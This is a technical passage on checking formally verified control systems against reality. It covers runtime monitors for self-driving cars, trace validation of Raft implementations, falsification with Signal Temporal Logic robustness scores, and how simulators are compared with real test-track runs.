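The matching theorem for a plant monitor guarantees that the car stays safe only if the fallback takes over from the last state in which everything was in order and the motion from then on fits the model. But the monitor detects a deviation only at the next reading. In the wet-road example, with one second between decisions, the car has by then travelled another 20 metres. Its brakes are also still wet, so its motion under the fallback still doesn't fit the model. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is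 possible unless the real system's deviation from the model has some known limit, and that without one the fallback is merely the best available attempt.

Sensor error complicates the work of both the controller and the monitor. If a sensor is never wrong by more than Δ, the controller must choose an action that is safe for *every* true value within Δ of the reading. The monitor should accept a pair of readings if *some* true values within Δ of them fit the model, since otherwise ordinary noise would often trigger false alarms.

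This tolerance can let a slow drift go undetected. In the 2018 paper's running example, one aircraft measures the constant speed of another with an error of up to Δ = 0.1. Readings of 0.5 and 0.7 are compatible because the true speed could be 0.6, and readings of 0.7 and 0.9 are compatible because it could be 0.8, but no constant speed fits all three. A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings accepts the whole series, and over n steps it may tolerate a drift of up to 2Δ(n + 1). Mitsch and Platzer fixed this by having the monitor track the range of true values that fit all the readings so far. After the first two readings, that range contains only 0.6, and the third reading leaves it empty. This method still assumes that the sensor's error stays within Δ. If a radar failed and reported a steady, plausible distance, the monitor would accept its readings indefinitely.

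### Autoware on simulated streets

Most tests of these monitors have used small robots or simple simulations. Ishii tried the idea on Autoware's path-following software and wrote the monitor by hand instead of generating it.

In Ishii's simplified model, the next target point is x metres ahead of the car and y metres to its left. As the car drives at speed v along an arc of curvature k (one divided by the arc's radius), the point moves according to

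x′ = v(ky − 1),  y′ = −vkx,  v′ = a

At each decision, the controller may pick any k and a that meet two conditions. The position condition is that the arc passes close enough to the target:

|k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε

where ε is the tolerance in metres and |k|ε is at most 1. The speed condition is that the car is already within the target range of speeds or has enough road left to get there.

Autoware steers for a point on its path by computing k = 2y/(x² + y²), the curvature of the arc that runs exactly through the point. With this k, the left side of the position condition is |k|ε²/2, which is at most half the tolerance, so the condition holds. However, as the car advances, Autoware switches to new points further along the path, whereas the model keeps the original point as its target until the car reaches it.

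Ishii proved two theorems about the model in KeYmaera X. The safety theorem guarantees that the target always stays within the band around the arc, and that the car's speed is in the right range whenever the car is within ε of the target. The liveness theorem guarantees that from any reachable state in which the car is moving and the target is ahead, some sequence of control choices brings the car to the target at a suitable speed. A further proof, done by hand, shows that this simple model can reproduce any run of the standard bicycle model of a car, provided the run starts in a permitted state and every steering and acceleration choice meets the two conditions.

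Ishii used recorded data to check whether the condition in that last result held. The data came from 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, in Tokyo, each beginning and ending at a standstill. Each task ran in two simulators, a lightweight program based on the bicycle model and AWSIM, which uses a game engine's physics. A script extracted windows from the recordings, starting one at every 50th step and ending it when the car reached the point it had been aiming for. Depending on the tolerances, this gave 2,651 to 2,817 windows for the lightweight simulator and 1,972 to 2,054 for AWSIM.

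With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the windows divided as follows.

| Outcome | Lightweight simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Met every condition and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Broke a condition but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Met every condition but missed the target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Began in a state the proof does not cover | 9.4% | 11.2% |

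Tightening the position tolerance to 5 centimetres cut the top row to 63.9% and 43.7%. Loosening it to 80 centimetres raised the row only to 84.9% and 80.7%. Ishii concludes that Autoware follows its path to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s. The fourth row stayed at zero for every tolerance tried, which Ishii takes as confirmation that the monitoring is sound, meaning that the car gets there whenever a window meets the conditions.

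That zero is an observation about these runs and does not follow from the liveness theorem. The theorem guarantees that *some* choice of controls reaches the target, but Autoware may make a different one. For example, suppose a car on a straight road should pass its target at 2 m/s or faster and can accelerate at 1.5 m/s². If it stops two metres short and stays there, it still has enough road to pick up speed, so it meets both conditions at every step but never arrives.

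This observation is also less surprising than it seems. Ishii left out windows whose recording ended before the car reached the target, so a car that stalled would probably have been excluded rather than counted as a miss. That leaves cars that pass the target too far to one side. On a straight path, the position condition is |y| < ε, so a car that meets it while passing the target is within ε of the target. For such cars, the zero count follows almost entirely from the geometry. It is good evidence that the script works, but the first row of the table is a better measure of Autoware.

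About a tenth of the windows in that row began in states that the proof does not cover, so they have no verdict. Seven tasks in the lightweight simulator and 19 in AWSIM left no recording. Ishii does not know why the AWSIM runs failed, but they tended to fail when the curvature exceeded 0.2, which is a bend with a radius under five metres. The 77.3% figure may therefore leave out some of the hardest driving.

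The script checks starting states and control choices, but it has no plant monitor to compare each movement with the equations. This matters little in the lightweight simulator, which is built on the bicycle model, but AWSIM's motion comes from a physics engine that nobody has proved to match that model. Both vehicles were simulated, and the proof covers only path-following. Ishii leaves two things to later work: collision avoidance and using the monitor to intervene while the car is driving.

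### Cedar: running the model beside the product

Comparison is simpler for software that has no physics in it. Cedar is Amazon's language for rules about who may do what, such as which employees may open a document. A Cedar program takes a set of policies and a request, and returns "allow" or "deny". *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cedar's developers wrote two versions of it. One is a short, plain model about which they could prove theorems, for instance that a policy forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. The other is the fast production code, written in Rust.

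The team tested the implementation against the model rather than proving that the two agree. A program generates random policies and requests, runs both versions on each, and reports any difference. This is *differential testing*, which Csmith used on compilers, except that here one of the two programs has been formally verified. The team used ordinary property tests for parts of the product that had no model.

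Carrying out the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the component that checks policies for mistakes before anyone uses them. The two kinds of testing exposed 21 more, in various parts of Cedar. These counts cannot be compared directly, because proof and testing examined different things. The proofs could find only errors in the design that the model expresses, and they did not cover most of the product's code. The tests could not have found a mistake that the model and the implementation shared.

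Comparing an implementation's output with the model's works only if the model specifies exactly one output for each situation. RSS permits a range of accelerations at a gap of 60 metres, so there is no single correct value to compare with the car's. With a control envelope like this, an engineer can only check whether the car's acceleration falls inside it, as the ModelPlex monitor does.

### Raft: checking recorded executions

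Systems that run on several computers can also behave in more than one way, since messages can arrive in any order. Raft is a widely used protocol for keeping identical copies of a list of commands on a group of computers, even when some of them crash. It has a published formal specification and a proof. But Lim reports in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* that the testing company Antithesis found bugs in every implementation it tested, and that these bugs broke Raft's central guarantee that the copies never disagree.

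Part of the reason is that programmers change the protocol to make it faster. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) gives an example from ZooKeeper, a coordination service that uses a similar protocol. In the code, an indivisible step of the protocol became several operations that run at the same time. Analyzing a model that has only the original step cannot reveal a bug that depends on the order of those operations.

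*Trace validation* looks for such gaps. The database company MongoDB describes the procedure for its own Raft-like protocol. Engineers run randomized tests, record what each server does, and translate the recordings so that a tool can compare them with a model in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its possible states and the steps between them. Like ModelPlex for a car, the tool checks whether the model can get from each recorded state to the next. The engineers do this after the run, so the check doesn't have to catch a problem in time for the system to react.

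In November 2026, Antithesis combined trace validation with proof for two Raft libraries used in production, one from the etcd project and one from HashiCorp. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) explains that the language model Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the TLA+ models from the libraries' code, while people reviewed the safety properties and decided which features to include. The team then alternated between searching the models for errors, testing the real libraries and attempting proofs. Each activity revealed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. They continued until the proofs succeeded and every recorded test run was consistent with the model.

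Adjusting a model until it fits the recordings is sound only if the model is also proved safe. A model that allowed every possible step would fit any recording, but it would also allow two leaders at once, so the safety proof would fail. The model therefore has to allow what the code did in each recording without allowing anything unsafe. Checking against recordings also addresses much of the worry about the AI-written Etcd model that Tolmach and Klaus described, which reproduced the textbook algorithm instead of the code. Such a model would soon fail to explain a recording from the real library.

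The proofs cover the designs of the two libraries, with the bugs patched and only the chosen features included. The evidence that the code matches these designs still comes from test runs, so the code could contain a bug that appears only in a sequence of crashes that no test produced. Antithesis chose to verify designs rather than code because the recent large proofs about machine code handle only sequential programs.

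When an implementation and its model disagree, either one may be wrong. Kuppe's *Validating System Executions With The TLAPlus Tools* describes a Microsoft system whose TLA+ specification was written after the code. Recordings from about 15 existing tests exposed several errors in the specification, including in how it handled messages with no entries or several entries. If the engineers had assumed the specification was right, they would have changed working code.

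Test recordings also contain only the situations that the tests created, so the monitoring company Datadog checks its systems while customers are using them. Couvrat (2026), in *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production*, describes FETCh, a tool that compares live behaviour with TLA+ specifications and that found a subtle bug conventional testing had missed.

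## What does simulation find that a proof leaves open?

Monitors and trace checks cover only the runs that a test suite or a day's traffic happens to produce. A simulator lets engineers choose the runs, including ones too dangerous to stage on a road.

### Locating a fault

Strauss and Mitsch demonstrate three uses of simulation alongside their proofs. The first is to test a controller whose refinement proof cannot be completed, such as the faulty one they used to try out their monitor. As a boundary test, they chose by hand a scenario in which the rear car accelerates as hard as it can whenever its own code allows. The car quickly reaches the point where free driving should end, so a single run showed that the faulty controller kept accelerating for one step too long. A gentler scenario might never have reached that point. They add that subtler bugs need an extensive search, which they left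 to future work.

The second use is for a model that nobody has proved safe. If a collision occurs without a monitor alarm, the model is wrong, but the engineer has to study the control decisions that led to the crash to find out what to repair. For example, with the misprinted safe distance and a two-second reaction time, the recording would show the rear car accelerating for two seconds from a gap that the formula wrongly treated as sufficient.

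The third use is choosing numbers for the symbols after the proofs are complete. In the runs with two cars driving towards each other, both accelerate at the maximum rate and then brake at the minimum rate b. The formula for the safe distance explains why they end up much further apart with a reaction time of 6 than with 1. For two cars at 20 m/s, with the values used earlier, it gives 163 metres for a reaction time of 1 second and 568 metres for 6 seconds. If both cars start braking as soon as the gap shrinks to that distance, each stops in 50 metres, which leaves 63 metres between them in the first case and 468 in the second. Both settings are safe, but the second would be useless on a narrow road.

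Each of these demonstrations uses one or two runs with hand-picked settings. They illustrate what simulation is for but don't estimate how many faults it would catch.

### Giving each run a score

*Falsification* is an automated search for a simulated run that violates a requirement. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan's *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* defines it as the counterpart of verification. A run depends on a starting state x₀ and on an input u that varies over time, such as the braking of the car ahead. Verification must show that the requirement holds for every x₀ and u, while falsification needs only one pair that violates it. Researchers have also used falsification on the software of insulin pumps, where a wrong dose can be fatal.

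The first step is to write the requirement in a logic that can express time. A common choice is *Signal Temporal Logic* (STL), which adds two operators to ordinary comparisons. G[0,4] P means that P holds throughout the next four seconds, and F[0,4] P means that P holds at some moment during them. The second step is to replace true and false by a number, the *robustness* of the run. It is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run violates it, and its size is the margin. The rules are short:

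| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| gap ≥ 15 | gap − 15 |
| P and Q | The smaller of the two scores |
| P or Q | The larger of the two scores |
| G[a,b] P | The smallest score of P between a and b |
| F[a,b] P | The largest score of P between a and b |

The requirement G[0,4] (gap ≥ 15) means that the gap between two cars must stay at least 15 metres for four seconds. Both cars start at 20 m/s, 30 metres apart. The lead car brakes for two seconds and then holds its speed, and the rear car does the same one second later. The cars brake at 4 m/s² in the first run and 8 m/s² in the second.

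| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, gap (m) | 30 | 28 | 24 | 22 | 22 | |
| Run 1, gap − 15 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 7 | **7** |
| Run 2, gap (m) | 30 | 26 | 18 | 14 | 14 | |
| Run 2, gap − 15 | 15 | 11 | 3 | −1 | −1 | **−1** |

The first run satisfies the requirement with 7 metres to spare, and the second violates it by 1 metre, although the cars never touch. Under a different requirement, F[3,4] (gap ≥ 20), the gap must be at least 20 metres at some moment in the last second, and the runs would score 2 and −6.

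### Searching for a negative score

In the third step, an optimiser searches for inputs that lower the score. A simple method, hill climbing, randomly changes the best input found so far and keeps the change if the score falls. In the example, it might start with braking at 4 m/s² and a score of 7. Braking at 3 gives 9, so the optimiser discards that change. Braking at 6 gives 3, so it keeps that one. A further change to 8 gives −1, a failure, which ends the search after four simulations. If each simulation had returned only "pass" or "fail", the first three would all have returned "pass", and nothing in those results would have directed the search towards harder braking.

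Real searches vary dozens of numbers at once, such as the throttle and brake settings in each five-second stretch of a drive. The optimiser can get stuck at an input where every small change moves the system further from a violation, even though other inputs would cause one, so engineers restart it from many random points.

Requirements that mix units cause another problem. One standard test requires that if a car's engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, then the car's speed stays below 35 for the first four seconds. An "if P then Q" is true when P is false or Q is true, so its score is the larger of the scores for "P is false" and "Q is true". If the engine peaks at 4,000 revolutions per minute, the first score is 1,000 and the second is at most 35. The overall score is then 1,000 whatever the car's speed, so it gives the optimiser no information about speed until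 the engine slows down.

When an optimiser finds an input with a negative score, anyone can rerun that input and check the result. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan call a search that finds no such input inconclusive, because the next run might still violate the requirement. They also call a failed search for a proof inconclusive.

Concluding more requires a separate argument about the runs in between. In the example, each extra 1 m/s² of braking lowers the score by 2 metres. An engineer who could prove that the score never falls faster than this could use the first run alone, which scored 7, to rule out a violation for any braking below 7.5 m/s². But such a limit may not exist for a car whose gearbox shifts or whose software switches modes, because a tiny change in the input can make the score jump.

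### Search and proof on the same designs

*Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* (Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on 11 Simulink models from an aerospace and defence company, with 92 written requirements. The company had put faults into the models, based on mistakes its engineers had seen before, and used them to assess the tools that vendors offered it.

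For testing, the researchers translated each requirement into a score and ran a 150-step hill-climbing search 30 times. For proof, they used QVTrace, a commercial model checker made by QRA, where two of them worked. They could not use Simulink Design Verifier because MathWorks' licence barred them from publishing such comparisons.

| Result from the model checker | Requirements | Testing found a violation | Still undecided |
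|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Violated | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| No violation up to some number of steps | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| Could not translate the model | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 92 | 40 | 11 |

Testing found every violation that the model checker found and 17 more, but it could not prove that any requirement held. Together the two methods settled 81 of the 92 requirements.

The third row of the table contains the most misleading results. When the model checker could not complete a full proof, it examined every run up to a certain number of steps. For a system of two connected water tanks, it checked ten requirements to between 90 and 260 steps and found no violations. Testing then found violations of eight of them at around step 500 or 1,000, when enough water had flowed in. The model checker could find these violations too if the tanks were smaller and their sensors closer together,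 because the violations would occur sooner. For six of the 17 requirements, the model checker could not complete even one step.

The 11 requirements in the fourth row are all for an aircraft autopilot, whose model includes continuous motion and wind. QVTrace could analyse the autopilot after the wind was removed and the continuous calculations were replaced with step-by-step ones, so a proof would apply to an aircraft in still air.

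Testing was weakest on a program that switches an aircraft to autopilot if something is wrong in the cockpit. The model checker found all six violations, in a fifth of a second on average. Testing also found all six, but it found two of them in only one of 30 repetitions. This is probably because the program works mostly with true and false signals. A true signal gets a tiny positive score and a false one a tiny negative score, so an optimiser has no gradient to follow.

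Nejati and colleagues recommend running the model checker first and then testing whatever it leaves undecided, because the checker's proofs took less than a second on average while one search took about six minutes. The advice is still sensible, but the timings are dated and come from one early model checker and one very simple search, run on faults that the company had planted.

### What newer search tools find

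A yearly competition compares the search tools. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) covers eight of them, along with plain random search. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement it entered for, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organisers then checked the reported inputs with an independent program wherever that program supported the model. One tool had reported violations that the program could not confirm, because the tool checks a run only at separate points in time and had missed what happened between them.

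One benchmark requirement is that a car with an automatic gearbox stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. Random search found no violation in 15,000 simulated drives. ATheNA, a tool that lets engineers add their own hints to the score that guides the search, also failed in all ten attempts, even with a hint to press the throttle and stay off the brake. GLLMPro, which uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs, found a violation on its first simulation every time. GPT-5 received the names of the inputs, including "throttle" and "brake", and could go straight to an extreme setting that an optimiser has to approach in small steps. It may also have recognised the benchmark, which researchers have used for years.

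On one of the requirements that combine engine speed and car speed, GLLMPro succeeded in eight of ten attempts, while random search succeeded in all ten. Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, and several of the tools needed tuning for each problem.

The competition also has a version of the following problem. Five cars drive in a line, and the search controls only the throttle and brake of the first. The requirement, called CC4, is

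G[0,65] F[0,30] G[0,5] (gap ≥ 8)

where the gap is the one between the last two cars. At every moment in the first 65 seconds, a stretch of five seconds in which the gap is at least 8 must begin within the next 30. Random search never violated this. CRLFal, which trains a neural network to choose each input as the run unfolds, did so in eight attempts out of ten, after 44 simulations on average. ForeSee, a tool designed to cope with mixed units, also succeeded in eight.

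The tool Part-X tries to supply the missing argument about coverage. It divides the possible inputs into regions, estimates the score in each from the runs so far, and gives 95% confidence bounds on the share of inputs that violate the requirement. For CC4 it found no violations, and both bounds were zero. Other tools have found violations of CC4, so the share cannot be exactly zero, though it could be too small to matter.

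A less excusable result came from a requirement on how long the gearbox must stay in second gear. Part-X found a violation in all ten attempts, yet both its lower and upper bounds on the share of violating inputs were zero. Random search needed 74 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs violate the requirement. Khandait and colleagues publish these bounds without analysing them in depth. Such bounds do not belong in a safety argument until the method has been tested on requirements where the answer is known.

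No tool tested on the steam condenser, a cooling system controlled by a neural network, found a violation of its requirement. These searches cannot determine whether the condenser is safe or violations are just rare.

### Attacking the proof's assumptions

Simulation can also test a proof's assumptions by including physics that the proof left out. Schwammberger and colleagues build a process on this idea, which they call corroborative verification and validation. Engineers use each method's results to check the others', and a simulated failure can lead them to revise the model behind a proof.

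Schwammberger and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "corroborate". In everyday use, a simulation corroborates a proof if the two agree. The philosopher Karl Popper used the word more strictly, for a claim that has survived a serious attempt to refute it. They aim for Popper's meaning, because a thousand easy drives on a dry road would agree with the safe-distance theorem without seriously testing it.

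Engineers can simulate the system at the limits of the proof's assumptions, such as the heaviest traffic it allows, and at the limits of its starting conditions. They can also look for situations in which proofs of two different properties call for conflicting actions.

The proof for the following car assumes that the brakes reach their full effect at once, which is one assumption a simulation can test. Suppose a more detailed simulator models braking that builds up steadily from zero to 4 m/s² over half a second. With the usual values, the cars start 56.5 metres apart and the rear car reaches 22 m/s before it brakes. It now needs 66 metres to stop instead of 60.5, and hits the stationary lead car at about 24 km/h. As on the wet road, the theorem is still true but does not cover this car, because the car's brakes do not behave as the theorem assumes.

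The engineer could add the gradual build-up of braking to the model and prove it safe again. A simpler repair is to count the half-second build-up as reaction time, which raises the safe distance to 73.4 metres. The simulated car then stops with about 11 metres to spare. But in the model, each car's acceleration stays constant between decisions, whereas it changes while braking builds up. The simpler repair therefore still needs either a further argument or more simulated runs at the new distance.

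Checking several rules together requires a precise way to judge a recorded run. Schwammberger and colleagues turn rules from the UK's Highway Code into *assertions*, questions a computer can answer from the recording. For a left turn, the reference point is the moment the car crosses the line at the end of the side road. One assertion is whether a pedestrian is in the road immediately ahead at that moment. Others cover the seconds before it, such as whether the car was signalling and whether it stayed behind a cyclist. Assertions can also cover the seconds afterwards or the whole run.

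The paper is a proposal with no experiments of its own, so it cannot show how often this process would uncover a bad assumption. The process also depends on the simulator correctly modeling the physics that the proof omitted. If braking force builds up faster in reality than in the simulator, the engineer will have lengthened the gap unnecessarily.

### Covering a whole family of scenarios

For some questions, engineers can replace the search with a calculation that covers every scenario within stated limits. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ain, Kole and colleagues did this for a drone that flies by fixed rules. The drone normally takes the step that brings it closest to its destination, but it climbs if an obstacle is in the way and steps sideways if a no-fly zone is.

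A simulation would fly the drone among obstacles and zones with chosen positions and sizes. Ain and colleagues instead left these positions and sizes as unknowns and used Z3, a solver that determines whether any values of the unknowns meet a set of conditions. They had Z3 search for a permitted arrangement, and a flight that follows the rules, in which the drone enters a forbidden place, runs out of battery or fails to land at its destination within K steps. If such a case exists, Z3 returns the arrangement and the flight. If none exists, the drone succeeds in every arrangement within the limits.

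There are far too many arrangements to simulate. One obstacle has 25,947 possible combinations of position and size in the ranges that Ain and colleagues list for their "safe" region, and one no-fly zone has 8,649. Two of each make about 5 × 10¹⁶ arrangements. Simulating them all at a million per second would take about 1,600 years. Z3 typically solved a query about such a family of arrangements within seconds on a grid 100 cells wide. The experiments went up to four obstacles and four zones.

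In one "risky" example, Z3 took 0.41 seconds to find an 8-by-6-cell no-fly zone that covered part of the drone's route near its start. A random search would probably have found it quickly too, because the ranges for the risky region put obstacles and zones on or near the route. The "safe" ranges keep them away from the route. On the three largest grids, all 13,836 answers for the safe region were that no violation exists, and all 10,766 for the risky region were that one does.

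These results show that the method is fast, but we learn little about the drone from them. In the safe example the paper explains in detail, every obstacle and zone lies at row 38 or beyond, and the drone never goes past row 28. A person could reach the same verdict by comparing those two numbers, and the drone never used its rules for avoiding obstacles. A more informative question would use obstacle and zone ranges that straddle the route, so that the answer depends on whether those rules work.

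The guarantee also holds only within the model. The model has no wind, the obstacles do not move, and the drone knows exactly where they are. The drone has no speed or momentum. It steps from one grid point to the next, and the solver checks those points but not the space between them. The family of scenarios does not include a drone that overshoots a turn by two metres or meets another aircraft.

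A simulator with realistic flight can examine some of what the solver leaves out. The solver's result would help engineers choose which flights to simulate, starting with those that have obstacles at the edge of the permitted ranges, where a small overshoot is most likely to turn a safe flight into a collision.

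## How is the simulator itself checked against the world?

A detailed simulator can expose a false assumption in a proof only if it isn't built on the same assumption. Suppose an engineer looks up the friction between tyre and road, finds a coefficient of 0.41, and multiplies it by gravity to get 4 m/s², the braking that the following-distance proof relies on. The engineer then uses the same coefficient in the simulator's tyre model. With both cars at 20 m/s and a gap of 56.5 metres, the simulated rear car stops just as it reaches the lead car's bumper in the worst case, as the theorem predicts. Ten thousand more runs with that coefficient also end without a collision, but they can't show whether the coefficient is wrong.

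If the real coefficient is 0.31, the tyres can slow the car at only about 3 m/s², and the real car hits the one in front, as it did on the wet road. More simulations would not have revealed this, because every one of them uses a coefficient of 0.41. A single stop on a test track would have revealed it, because the model predicts a braking distance of 50 metres from 20 m/s and the real car would need about 66.

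Shared errors are often harder to spot than this. The proof and simulator teams may work separately but fit their numbers to track measurements from the same afternoon, so an error in those measurements can affect both. Realistic graphics do not help either, since a simulator can draw a wet road convincingly and still give it the grip of a dry one.

Engineers can remove some shared errors by replacing modelled parts with real ones. In *model-in-the-loop* testing, everything is a model, including the controller. *Software-in-the-loop* testing runs the real code, *hardware-in-the-loop* testing runs it on the car's real computer, and *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing puts a real car on a track and simulates only the traffic around it. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing is the only one of the four that could have caught the wrong coefficient, because it uses real tyres.

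### How close is close?

Saying that a simulator "matches" a car requires defining a match. A precisely defined match is called *conformance*, and it has several definitions, which suit different purposes.

The obvious measure of agreement compares two recordings moment by moment. If x(t) is the simulated value at time t and y(t) the measured one, they agree to within ε if |x(t) − y(t)| ≤ ε at every t. This works well for positions, which change smoothly, but badly for quantities that jump, such as acceleration. Suppose the simulated car switches from accelerating at 2 m/s² to braking at 4 m/s² after 2.0 seconds, and the real car does the same after 2.1 seconds. For a tenth of a second the two accelerations differ by 6 m/s², so the smallest ε that holds is 6 m/s², the same as if the real car had never braked.

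A looser definition allows a small error in time as well as in value. Two recordings are (τ, ε)-close if, for every moment t in either one, the other has a moment s with |t − s| ≤ τ such that the value at s is within ε of the value at t. With τ = 0.1 seconds, the late-braking car now matches the simulated one exactly, while the car that never braked does not.

This definition can be too loose, because it matches each moment separately and ignores the order of events. If the simulated car taps its brakes twice in quick succession and the real car taps them once, every moment in one recording may still have a match in the other. The *Skorokhod distance* instead applies a single retiming to the whole recording, which can stretch or squeeze time but must keep events in order. The error of a retiming r is the larger of the greatest shift in time, |r(t) − t|, and the greatest remaining difference,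 |x(t) − y(r(t))|. The distance is the smallest error that any retiming can achieve (strictly, the greatest lower bound of these errors). Since this combines seconds and metres in a single number, somebody has to decide how many metres are as bad as a second.

All of these methods compare one recording with another. A model used in a proof usually allows many behaviours, so there is no single simulated run to compare with. *Reachset conformance* instead compares a measured run with R(t), the set of all states the model can be in at time t, given the starting state and the limits on whatever is uncertain. The run conforms if its state lies inside R(t) at every moment of measurement.

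Suppose a model assumes that a car at 20 m/s brakes at some rate between 3 and 5 m/s². It then predicts that the car will travel between 30 and 34 metres in two seconds. A real car that travels 33 metres conforms to the model, but one that travels 35 metres refutes it. The engineer could then widen the range to include braking as weak as 2.5 m/s², which just covers the measurement. With the usual values for everything else, this change would increase the safe following distance from 76.7 to 92.8 metres.

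Reachset conformance checks each measurement only against the values the model allows at that moment, so it can accept a run that the model could never produce as a whole. Suppose the model's braking rate is unknown but constant, and the engineer records only speed. Starting from 20 m/s, the model allows 15 to 17 m/s after one second and 10 to 14 m/s after two. A real car that slows to 17 m/s and then to 12 m/s passes both checks, although a car that brakes at a constant rate and reaches 17 m/s after one second must be at 14 m/s after two. This does not matter for a requirement about single moments, such as a speed limit, but it does for one that links different moments, such as "the braking must not suddenly get harder". The ModelPlex monitor is stricter in this respect because it compares successive readings.

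### Carrying a requirement across the gap

Measuring closeness lets us use the margin in a simulated run to draw conclusions about the real car. In the earlier example, two cars had to stay at least 15 metres apart for four seconds, and the gentler run had a robustness score of 7, meaning that the gap never fell below 22 metres. If the real gap is always within 3 metres of the simulated one, it never falls below 19 metres, so the real run has a score of at least 4.

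The same argument covers more complicated requirements. The score of a formula in Signal Temporal Logic is built by taking the smaller or larger of other scores, and if every number in a list moves by at most ε, the smallest and largest move by at most ε too. So, provided that the elementary scores are plain differences like "gap − 15",

real score ≥ simulated score − ε

and, by the same reasoning, the real score is at most the simulated score plus ε. A simulated run therefore has three possible consequences. With ε = 3 metres they look like this:

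| Simulated score | Real score lies between | Conclusion about the real run |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 and 10 | Meets the requirement |
| 2 | −1 and 5 | Undecided |
| −1 | −4 and 2 | Undecided |
| −6 | −9 and −3 | Violates the requirement |

The simulated failure at −1 is thus no proof that the real car would fail.

Timing errors use up some of the margin. In the gentler run the gap never shrinks faster than 4 metres per second, so a timing error of up to half a second adds at most 2 metres to the allowance. That brings the total to 5 metres, still less than 7. A signal that jumps has no maximum rate of change, so the engineer has to tighten the deadline instead. If the real brakes must come on within one second and the timing error is at most 0.1 seconds, the simulated brakes must come on within 0.9 seconds.

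Reachset conformance needs no margin, because if every state in R(t) is safe and the real car's state is always in R(t), the real car is safe. The safe-distance theorem would apply to a real road through this argument. Widening the model therefore increases the required following distance without making the guarantee less certain.

A bound on the mismatch also applies only to a particular length of run. Suppose the simulated braking is wrong by 0.1 m/s². If nothing corrects the error, the simulated car will be out of position by 5 centimetres after one second, 1.25 metres after five and 20 metres after twenty. A controller that keeps measuring the gap ahead will correct much of this drift, so a simulator that poorly predicts a car following a fixed list of commands can still predict the same car well under control. The reverse also happens when a small difference in timing changes the software's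 decision and the simulated and real runs diverge.

### What a measurement can settle

All of this depends on ε, which must bound the mismatch between the simulator and the world in every run for which the simulator will be used. Measurements can't establish such a bound, because the largest mismatch measured is only a lower limit on the largest there is. If the bound is 3 metres, one run with a mismatch of 4 metres refutes it, but even after a hundred runs below 3 metres, the next could exceed it because the vehicle is on a painted line, has hot brakes, or is behind a lorry throwing up spray.

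Statistics allow a weaker claim. If 59 runs, chosen at random from the conditions of actual use, all stay within the bound, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such runs would break it. But this doesn't limit how far those runs could exceed the bound. A car might match its simulator to within a metre on 97 drives out of 100 and differ from it by 30 metres on the other three.

It also matters that the inputs are chosen at random, and falsification doesn't choose them that way. It deliberately looks for strange inputs that cause failures, such as a lead car that brakes, accelerates and brakes again in a pattern no driver would produce. Nobody has compared the simulator with a real car on these inputs. Some of the failures it finds will be real and others will come only from errors in the simulator, so someone has to test them on a track to tell which are which.

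### Simulated failures on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked their simulator against a real self-driving car at an industrial test site. They used Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, both in the car and in the simulator.

They described the test situation in Scenic, a programming language for scenarios. A Scenic program sets out a scene and leaves some quantities open within stated ranges. A computer draws values from those ranges, and each set of values is one concrete test. In the main scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway and then walks on. The program left open how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far the pedestrian gets before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasts. The safety requirement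 was also written as a formula, so the computer could score every run.

The team simulated 1,294 cases and used the scores to pick seven for the track, choosing a set that included clear failures, narrow passes and comfortable passes. A dummy played the pedestrian. Because the same test can turn out differently each time, they repeated the cases, for 23 runs in all.

| Verdict in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
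|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 | 14 |

The simulator worked well for choosing what to test. On the track, 63% of runs of the cases it had marked as unsafe were unsafe, compared with 7% of the other runs. Finding dangerous cases by trying all 1,294 on the track would have taken far longer.

The results are much weaker evidence that the car is safe. One run was safe in the simulator but unsafe on the track, which is the kind of error that matters most to anyone who wants to replace track tests with simulation, and 15 runs are too few to show how common it is. Even if the runs had been independent, agreement in 14 of 15 runs would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%. For the unsafe cases, the range is about 24% to 91%. The runs were also repeats of seven hand-picked cases, so the percentages do not estimate how often the simulator would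 be right across the whole scenario.

Besides the verdicts, Fremont and colleagues compared the simulated and real paths of the car and the pedestrian, using measures such as the Skorokhod distance. The paths had similar shapes but differed measurably. Some of the variation came from the driving software, which does not behave identically even in two simulations of the same case, but the simulations differed less from each other than from the track tests. The team suggested that the unsafe behaviour might be due to faults in how the software perceived the pedestrian, predicted the pedestrian's path and planned the car's response.

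This scenario is sensitive to timing. A car turning at 5 m/s covers 1.5 metres in 0.3 seconds. If the dummy sets off 0.3 seconds late, or the car detects it that much sooner, a near miss can become a comfortable pass even if the simulated physics is correct. Such near misses fall in the undecided zone of the margin argument. Nobody had a proven ε for this car and simulator, so the comparison could not transfer a guarantee from one to the other. It did directly measure the mismatch in seven cases, which is more than most simulator users have.

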